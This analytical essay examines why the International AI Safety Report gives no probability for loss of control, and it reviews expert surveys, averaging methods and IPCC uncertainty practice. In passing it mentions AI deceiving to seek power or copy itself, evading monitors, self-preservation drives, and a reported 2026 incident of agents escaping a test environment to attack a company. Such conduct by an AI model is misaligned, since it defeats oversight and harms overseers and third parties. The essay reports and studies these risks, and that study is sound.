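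Officials may have more reason than scientists to be wary of a probability. If an international report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, members of parliament will ask the minister what the government is doing about it, and whether it is enough. A statement that experts disagree would put much less pressure on the minister. But an official who wants a bigger budget for AI safety, or who is trying to get a sceptical minister to act, could find a figure of 10% very useful.

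According to the July 2025 list, panel members would also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This is a larger role than giving advice, and someone who has to defend a document at home will care more about whether each sentence is defensible there. By November 2025 the official description of the panel was narrower. In the Second Key Update, Bengio stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorsed any particular policy. The 2026 edition has the same wording, but the contributor pages of the interim report and the 2025 edition do not.

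The statement makes clear that a government doesn't commit itself to anything by nominating an expert, but it is less useful as a description of what happened in the meetings. A nominee could object that a figure rests on a poor survey or that it will mislead people, and both objections are technical feedback. Either could come from a scientist worried about quality or an official worried about headlines, and the Chair might find it hard to tell which.

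The report's wording on cyber attacks became firmer from one edition to the next, even though state-sponsored hacking is far more awkward diplomatically than an abstract argument about future AI. This suggests that government nominees were not softening everything uncomfortable. They might still have softened the wording on loss of control, where the evidence is weaker and a request for caution sounds more reasonable. But no known document or statement shows a nominee asking for a probability to be removed.

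The clearest sign of politics is a name that is no longer there. The panel changed as follows, according to the membership lists and summaries by Bengio (2024), Bengio (January 2025) and Bengio and colleagues (2026), together with the July list and the November update:

| Date | Countries | Other bodies | US nominee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
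| January 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| July 2025 | 30 (two seats vacant) | EU, UN, OECD | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| November 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | The update names no members |
| February 2026 | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | None |

The United States remained involved after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Half a year later it had a new nominee, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the count of 30 countries in November suggests that it was still participating then. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department didn't respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The United States may have objected to the content, and it may also have been withdrawing from international commitments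 generally, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the month before publication.

The Report's advisers "provided technical feedback only", so strictly there was nothing to sign. Bengio's remark about signing suggests that governments nonetheless treat a place on the list of advisers as a form of support, regardless of what the front page says, and that they can withhold it if they don't like the result. This gives them some influence over the text, because the Report loses standing each time an important country leaves.

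The edition that the United States declined to sign is vaguer about the likelihood of loss of control than the 2025 edition, which had an American nominee. The drafters may have softened the wording in a failed attempt to keep American support, or they may not have considered the United States at all. The American departure is compatible with both explanations, so it is little evidence of why the report gives no probability.

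The UK has a more permanent position than any panel member because it hosts the secretariat, which under the 2024 rules should advise the Chair on making the Report "suitable for a policy audience". Staff in one government therefore have a regular say in how the Report presents its findings. They could argue against giving a probability because ministers would misread it, or for giving one because ministers find it useless to be told that experts disagree. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim report and the 2025 edition that the UK had agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and there is no sign that the secretariat took either side.

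### What the writers and the Chair have said

On The AI Policy Podcast, Clare recalled that the governments meeting at Bletchley Park were hearing views of AI that ranged from very hyped-up to very "Doom-focused", with little agreement on what the technology could do. The Report was supposed to give them a shared base of evidence. That purpose may help explain why the Report doesn't assign probabilities to catastrophic risks, though Clare didn't draw this conclusion himself. If ministers were already hearing too many confident opinions, experts' personal probabilities of doom could seem like just another set of opinions.

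He said the team approached loss of control, which he called "quite a complex or fraught risk", by breaking it down into the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control and looking at the evidence for each. He added that there was no clear model of which capabilities, at what level, would make such a scenario possible. Without one, nobody can calculate a probability from test results. If an AI system's success rate at evading a monitor rose from 20% to 60%, the probability of loss of control could rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 15%, depending on the missing model. Someone would have to make a judgment, and the team chose to report the capabilities instead.

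Clare gave a good argument for making such judgments when he explained, in the same conversation, why the 2026 edition has scenarios and forecasts. He said that when the pace of progress is so uncertain, it is tempting to "throw up your hands", but that this isn't very useful for readers, so the team wanted to give a more concrete sense of what could happen. This argument applies equally well to loss of control, where the uncertainty is at least as great and readers have even less to go on. When he discussed that section, Clare didn't explain why the team stopped short of numbers.

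Casper said risks are hard to estimate because testing can reveal only some of the bad things a model can do, so the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst that could happen after release. He gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that affirmed users excessively, sometimes to the point of encouraging suicide or feeding delusions, which OpenAI hadn't caught before deployment. If he is right, clean test results alone can't justify a very low probability of disaster.

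Casper's other point was that the likelihood of some incidents depends mainly on unsolved technical problems, while the likelihood of others depends on failures by people and institutions. Estimating the likelihood of loss of control would require knowing how careful companies will be in several years, as well as what their models can do. Both points justify wide ranges, but they don't justify giving no range, and Casper didn't argue that they did.

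He and Clare had also searched the Report for words such as "uncertain", "unclear", "debate" and "lacking", and found 283 in about 150 pages. Casper took this as a lesson in humility, and perhaps in precaution. The count shows that the writers were candid about the limits of the evidence, but not how large the uncertainty is in any particular case.

Clare passed on a correction from his fellow lead writer, Prunkl, about the "evidence dilemma", the Report's name for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late. She thinks it isn't really a dilemma, because governments can also respond by producing better evidence. She has a point, and the Report is itself an attempt to do this. But a government that commissions research is still waiting, and whether it can safely wait depends on how likely things are to go wrong before the results come in.

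Bengio has described the purpose similarly, writing in his post on the interim report that it clarified where scientists were uncertain or disagreed, which should motivate research "to clear the fog". Mapping the disagreement was a goal in its own right for him, and he may have thought that a single number would hide it. That would be a fair objection to an average, but not to a range or a full set of estimates. Neither this post nor his forewords to the three editions explains why the Report gives no probability of loss of control. He or a colleague may have explained it in a talk or an interview, but for now any account of the motive is an inference.

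Bengio is careful to separate his personal opinions from his role as Chair. When he spoke to Transformer for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year and that people couldn't be in "total denial" about them now that there was empirical evidence. Speaking as an AI researcher rather than as Chair, he added that the growing evidence made him more optimistic about international agreement, because agreement was in countries' rational interest. He gave no probability of catastrophe in either role.

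Even if Bengio had given a probability, it wouldn't have been the Report's, because a disclaimer separates each edition from its contributors' views. (The 2026 edition uses the softer wording "does not necessarily represent".) This doesn't matter for a measured frequency, which is the same whoever reports it, but a subjective probability is always someone's judgment, and under the disclaimer an unattributed one would be nobody's. The 2026 edition avoided this problem for AI progress by attributing each estimate to the group that made it. It could have done the same for loss of control without needing Bengio, the panel or any government to agree with the figure.

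## Surveys and forecasts that do give numbers

Hundreds of AI specialists and thousands of AI researchers have given numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Some of these estimates were published before the interim report, and others only after the 2026 edition. They can't be combined into a single estimate, because each study asked a different group a different question, and "catastrophe" can mean anything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction.

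### A million deaths or $100 billion

The most detailed numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. The team asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-designed weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought a risk was to cause each level of harm by 2030. The points on the top level were that expert's probability of a catastrophe, and the team averaged them.

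Assuming companies and governments carry on as before, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The category closest to loss of control, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, averaged about 17%. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines this category to include systems that use deception to seek power or spread copies of themselves.

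An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The category therefore included both a wave of cybercrime that cost $150 billion and killed nobody, and human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times the threshold number of people. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because, by some estimates, the damage had already passed that figure.

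So a government can't use the 21.5% as the probability of a million deaths, let alone of extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that different experts may have pictured different routes to the threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* said in its first sentence that the experts saw about a one-in-five chance of a disaster with millions of deaths, and mentioned the $100 billion alternative further down. Its five risks also left out AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, but included false information, at 12.8%, because Axios used the study's own top five, which ranks risks by average severity across all levels of harm.

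These averages may be too high. The experts also answered for a scenario in which companies and governments take pragmatic precautions, and even then every one of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The 24 include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. These are real harms, but a 5% chance that they reach the scale of a million deaths or its equivalent within five years is hard to believe. The answer format may be partly responsible, because an expert who spreads 100 points over five boxes and leaves five in the last one to be safe assigns a 5% probability to catastrophe.

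The choice of experts probably skews the results in the same direction. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. A computer scientist who dismisses the idea of AI seeking power is unlikely to have specialized in it, so few such people would have rated that category. Saeri and colleagues list these limits and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

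The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This shows roughly how much the average might have changed with another panel of the same kind. It doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, and the study reports that they diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance of catastrophe, that method would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

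The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is safer to calculate, because it is the sum of their probabilities whether or not the risks are correlated. The probabilities of the five risks with the highest severity add up to 0.9. The other 13 risks with at least a 10% probability add at least 1.3, and the remaining six, at 5% or more, add at least 0.3. By the panel's averages, at least about 2.5 of the 24 risks should reach the catastrophic level by 2030 if nobody does anything new. One disaster could count under several headings, and people would argue about whether AI had caused it. But the five-year horizon and low threshold make the forecast partly testable, unlike a forecast of extinction this century.

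The scenario with precautions is the most useful part of the study for policy. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the experts' average probability fell from about 17% to 9% for AI that pursues its own goals, and from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. The finding that such efforts would nearly halve the risk might have reassured Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee who feared that readers of the interim report would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. Taken at face value, an eight-point cut in the probability of a $1 trillion loss would reduce the expected loss by $80 billion. However, the team described the precautions in a single sentence, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

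The 2026 edition couldn't have cited this study, which came out four months later. But the team collected all its answers in the three months before the Report's cut-off for evidence, so a large expert elicitation on catastrophic risk was practical at the time. Stephen Casper, one of the Report's writers, is among the study's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel.

### What AI researchers answer

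AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, has asked a broader group about a worse event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The preprint appeared in January 2024, so all three editions of the International AI Safety Report could have used it.

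The researchers gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version of the question has no end date, and another covers the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports a median of 5% or 10% for each version. This event is far more extreme than the one in the MIT study. It is also closer to loss of control, because permanent disempowerment is clearly a loss of control of some kind. But it includes extinction by other routes, such as a virus that a terrorist designs with AI's help, and it excludes any loss of control from which people eventually recover.

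A median also hides the spread of answers. The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question gave estimates ranging from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and arrived at 10%. That figure doesn't belong with the expert evidence because, as Kauk says, the models' answers probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

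AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. It kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median on the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

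The doubling of the median in one year may reflect a fairly small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median often stays at one round number until enough people change their answers, then jumps to the next. Only 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher. If one respondent in fifty had chosen 5% instead of 10%, the median would again have been below 10%.

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited didn't answer. About 760 people gave a probability of 10% or more, which is 51% of respondents but only 4% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could in theory be anywhere above 4%, depending on what the people who didn't answer think. AI Impacts argues that the bias is small, and its evidence is fairly good. The invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the group paid people to respond, and 95% of those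 who answered the first question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%, so an excess of worried specialists among the respondents can't explain the result.

If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as those who have studied it, 5% may be what people write when a risk seems small but not absurd. AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. That gap separates Ann and Bob, who would buy the $1 billion safety measure in the earlier example, from Carol, who wouldn't. A survey in which most people pick 1%, 5% or 10% may not show which of these views they hold.

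Wording strongly affected answers to other questions in the same survey. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest round gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is surprising, and the authors say they can't fully explain it. Answers about extinction varied much less between versions of the question, but every version mentioned extinction, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for this framing.

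People rarely bring up existential risk when they answer an open question. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named it as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about the false information already circulating. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% considered AI-generated false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

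These surveys show that a large share of AI researchers don't consider the risk negligible. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, and AI Impacts itself says that people should treat the numbers as rough estimates. AI Impacts also thinks that its latest survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

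### Forecasters and their track records

The Forecasting Research Institute, which supplied the forecasts in the 2026 edition, asks superforecasters as well as AI experts, because knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. Saeri and colleagues cite the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for a probability of roughly 3% that AI causes human extinction this century. They also cite its finding that experts on a subject often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, a disagreement that a single figure doesn't show.

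The difference is even larger for 2030. Estimates of an AI catastrophe by then ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in the tournament and a related project. The highest figure in the MIT study, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range. Part of the reason is that the tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths, 800 times the MIT threshold, and only the MIT study had a financial alternative, set at $100 billion. The rest could come from the choice of participants, the format or three more years of AI progress, but the studies give no way to separate these. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", but this doesn't hold for the tournament, and they concede in a note that the comparison is difficult.

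The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the panel makes specific, quantifiable forecasts about AI, which the institute later scores. In late spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which at least 10% of the world's population dies. The article calls this programme the best attempt it knows of to predict such things. It concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

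Scoring is an advantage because, after a few years, it will show which panellists tend to be right about AI. The institute can score many questions that resolve within that time, such as how many working hours will involve AI. But no catastrophe has ever killed hundreds of millions of people, so scores can't reveal whether a forecaster can distinguish a 1% chance of one from a 10% chance. A panellist can score very well on short-term questions by extending trends, a skill that may be of little use in forecasting an event that would break them.

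Individual insiders have no track record on this question either, and selection bias affects their figures more than any others. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

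No two of the main studies asked about the same event over the same period, apart from the two AI Impacts surveys:

| Study | Who answered | Event | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saeri and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 272 AI risk experts, 34–163 per risk | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | To 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
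| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Open-ended, or 100 years in one version | Median of 5% or 10% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | The same | The same | Mean of 18.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | Roughly 3% |

### Why experts disagree

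Under the 2024 drafting rules, the Report's writers were to acknowledge why experts disagree as well as where. A list of probabilities does little to explain why. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts about their reasons by having them rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field had distilled from earlier interviews with AI researchers. The paper doesn't report any probability of catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)".

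The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while 51% expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

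The 2026 edition explains in one sentence that sceptics doubt either that the capabilities will arrive or that dangerous behaviour would escape monitoring. Field's results suggest that both doubts are common among experts and that such doubts tend to go together, so that someone who thinks AI is easy to switch off is also likely to think that it will have no goals. If so, Ann and Bob disagree about every step for the same reason, which is that they have different views of what AI is. Ann's probabilities are all lower than Bob's, and the gap grows when they multiply the steps together.

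Field also found that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who think a risk is nonsense don't usually read up on it. When Field had participants read a short text on AI safety, their opinions barely changed. One would expect a larger change if ignorance were the main obstacle,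 though a page or two may be too little to produce it.

The sample is small, and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part. Around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Field's results also show how little a verbal statement reveals about probability. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and often hears others say 50% could reasonably hold both views. A report that gave only one of these results would make the experts sound alarmed or calm, depending on which it chose.

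### Five experts and three averages

Even if everyone answered the same question, a report that wanted to give one figure would have to combine the answers. Suppose that five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) / 5 = 15.2%.

A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An expert at 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. To find the geometric mean of the odds, multiply all five together and take the fifth root:

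(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042.

Odds of 0.042 correspond to a probability of 0.042 / 1.042, or 4.0%.

The highest of these results is almost four times the lowest, although all three are calculated from the same five experts' estimates. The choice among them would matter to a government deciding whether to fund a measure that costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above 10%, and only the arithmetic mean is above 10%.

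The arithmetic mean is right if one of the five experts is correct and nobody knows which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the truth is 50%, which alone adds ten percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing with different errors, and if mistaking 1% for 0.1% is about as serious as mistaking 50% for 9%. The median suits anyone who wants to keep a few extreme answers from determining the result.

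A writing team that used the arithmetic mean would also give its most pessimistic experts a great deal of influence, while one that used the geometric mean of odds would let a single extreme optimist pull the figure down. If the most optimistic expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 15.2%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 4.0% to 1.7%. If the most worried expert instead moves from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 23.2%, and the geometric mean of odds rises only to 6.1%. The median remains 5% in both cases.

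The results of real surveys also depend on which average is reported. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median on the general question was 10% and the mean 18.3%, so using the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the reported risk. The Report's Chair would have had to defend the choice of average to nominees of some thirty governments, and either side of the argument could have called it biased.

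Publishing the distribution of answers avoids having to choose an average. In the pooled answers that Portfolio reports, 49% of the researchers put the probability of extinction or a comparable disempowerment below 10%, 25% put it between 10% and 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. These figures still depend on whom AI Impacts asked and how. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report could have included a similar breakdown from the 2023 results.

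### How the Report's capability forecasts have fared

The 2026 edition's forecasts of AI progress offer a partial check on whether expert forecasts about AI are accurate. In two of them, AI has an even chance of solving 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

The scores that made news in 2026 were for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which has research-level problems. In September, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it. This score can't be compared directly with the forecast because it covers a different tier and comes from a corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, released that version in June after addressing errors in 42% of all the problems. Some errors in the older version may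 have made a perfect score impossible, even for someone who solved every problem correctly.

Still, a model that solves nearly all the research-level problems would hardly fail a quarter of the undergraduate-level ones, so AI has very probably passed both thresholds. This proves little about the first forecast, since an event with a 50% chance should happen half the time. It is more informative about the second, because the experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 75% before 2030, and it apparently got there more than three years early.

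The Report also gives a seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that measures this, published a new set of tasks in January 2026. Its post *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The Report's figure covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025, for which METR's new estimate, about 196 days, had barely changed. The Report's figure of just over two hours for the best systems also came from the older tasks, so it can't be used as a baseline for newer results.

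A fairer test starts from a model that METR measured on the new tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 214 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, the best model six months later should have managed

214 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 388 minutes,

or about six and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed about 12 hours. A correction that METR made in March would lower the GPT-5 figure by up to a fifth, which would only widen the gap. Two models make for a rough test, and each measurement has a wide margin of error. But the UK's AI Security Institute also found a faster pace in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), where it put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Beyond 16 hours, METR considers its own measurements unreliable, so nobody can use this yardstick to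 check how the trend has continued since.

Both forecasts were too slow, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself said in 2026 that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. The evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and progress has been unusually quick, so experts may not have underestimated progress in other fields by as much. It still gives some reason to think that the 2026 edition's forecasts of very rapid progress, 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters, were too low.

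This has limited consequences for estimates of catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, Ann reached 1% and Bob 20% by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, the first of which was that developers build sufficiently capable agents. If rapid progress convinces both of them that this step is certain, Ann's estimate rises to 2% and Bob's to 25%. Bob's estimate is still more than twelve times Ann's because most of their disagreement was about the other two steps, which the capability forecasts don't cover.

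Faster progress might also affect the second step, since it leaves less time to prepare safeguards. If Ann doubled her probability that safeguards won't be ready, her estimate would be 4%. Whether she should depends on a different kind of evidence, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to SMARTmania. All the surveys described here collected their answers before the incident.

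## How other scientific assessments state likelihood, and how readers understand it

When the UK government announced the Report's principles in February 2024, it described them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has spent a quarter of a century working out how to tell governments how likely something is. Its rules support the Report's choice not to give a probability for loss of control more than one might expect, but they also call for things that the Report doesn't provide.

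### Likelihood and confidence at the IPCC

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave the IPCC's authors two separate scales. The likelihood scale ties seven terms to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
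| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors may treat the boundaries as fuzzy. If authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to any of the likelihood terms. They also say authors should use "about as likely as not" only when they judge the chances to be roughly even, not when they don't know the likelihood.

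The confidence scale has five steps, from "very low" to "very high", and describes how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings. The resulting confidence level is separate from the probability of an outcome. For example, you can have very high confidence that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four. If a stranger shows you a bent coin, you might put the chance of heads at 50% but have very little confidence in that figure.

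Authors generally state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If they have robust evidence or high agreement, but not both, they give a probability or a level of confidence if they can. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. For processes that are poorly known or impossible to measure, they should also explain what governs the outcome and which indicators to watch.

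### Loss of control under the IPCC's rules

An IPCC author rating the likelihood of loss of control would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number. The evidence consists of AI behaviour in laboratory tests and arguments about future systems, and experts' estimates range from near zero to above 50%. The lack of a probability in the Report is therefore not unusual by IPCC standards.

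The 2026 edition's forecasts of AI progress fit IPCC practice less well, because the IPCC generally gives probabilities only for findings in which it has high confidence. An IPCC author could hardly have claimed high confidence in either the 20% chance of very rapid progress that experts gave or the 8% that superforecasters gave. The edition does follow IPCC practice where it leaves probabilities out.

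But Bengio and colleagues attributed those forecasts to the people who made them, and a survey result describes the views of the people surveyed. One can be sure that half the researchers in a sample gave a risk at least a 10% chance without being sure that the risk is 10%. The IPCC's bar applies to its authors' own judgment of an event, and doesn't obviously stop them from reporting others' estimates.

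Mastrandrea and colleagues also treat risk as a function of probability and consequence, as the Report's glossary does, and conclude that unlikely but extreme outcomes can be especially important. They encourage IPCC authors to quantify these outcomes where possible and to describe them in words elsewhere. They also want authors to judge causes and effects separately, because a finding that B will probably follow if A happens can be solid even if nobody knows how likely A is. The 2025 edition of the Report did roughly this when Bengio called the arrival of the capabilities needed for loss of control "unlikely" unless progress was extremely rapid. The 2026 edition has no such conditional judgment, and its phrase "sufficiently likely" is hard to reconcile with the advice to avoid findings so general that they lose their meaning.

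Adopting the IPCC's scale wouldn't have helped much, though. Ann puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, Bob at 20% and Carol at 0.01%, and all three estimates count as "unlikely" on this scale. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 74% of the pooled answers put extinction or a comparable disempowerment below 25%. The Report could have stated truthfully that about three-quarters of the surveyed researchers thought this outcome unlikely, but a minister would have learned very little from that. The $1 billion safety measure is worth buying at almost every probability in the "unlikely" range. Even the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both Carol's estimate, at which the measure isn't worth buying, and an estimate of 0.5%, at which it is.

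The width of the ranges also affects estimates based on the 2025 edition's "unlikely". An earlier toy calculation used 10% for the word, along with the experts' forecast of rapid progress, and gave a 28% chance that dangerous capabilities arrive soon. Using the IPCC's range of 0–33% instead gives a chance of 20% to 46%. A scale for catastrophes would need more steps at the low end, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

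The IPCC's three working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways in its 2007 report. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the group on physical science mostly used likelihoods, and the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. The third group, which covers ways to cut emissions, used a qualitative approach. The IPCC's guidance for the report notes that the natural and social sciences work with quite different kinds of information, and that the third group deals mainly with the social sciences.

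A comparison with the IPCC's statements about temperature is a little unfair, because loss of control depends on people's precautions as well as on the technology. The IPCC group that studies what governments and industries will do about emissions is a closer comparison, and it also described uncertainty mostly in words.

### Emissions scenarios without odds

The IPCC's most contested decision to withhold probabilities was about future emissions. In a special report in 2000, it described dozens of paths that greenhouse gas emissions might take by 2100, depending on factors such as population, technology and economic growth. The IPCC wrote that no scenario was the most likely or a best guess, and gave none a probability.

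The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), arguing that assessing the likelihood of warming has to come first. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument, made by him and others, that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do so themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases. For example, a city that builds its sea wall for the middle scenario has implicitly judged how likely the worse scenarios are, even if its planners never wrote down a number.

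Schneider had an example that July, when climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming assumed that all 35 of their scenarios were equally likely. This makes the odds depend on how many scenarios of each kind the scenario writers happened to produce. If 10 of the 35 led to warming above some limit, equal weights would give a 29% chance of passing it. Adding five more variants of the high-emission scenarios would raise the chance to 15 in 40, or 37.5%, although nothing about the world had changed.

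Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted scientists to research all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. The IPCC places them among those who see climate change as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which the models' structure and input values are unknown or contested. Probabilities from experts may then give a false picture of what is uncertain. A 20% chance of high emissions looks just like a 20% chance of rain, but weather forecasters have thousands of past forecasts to check against.

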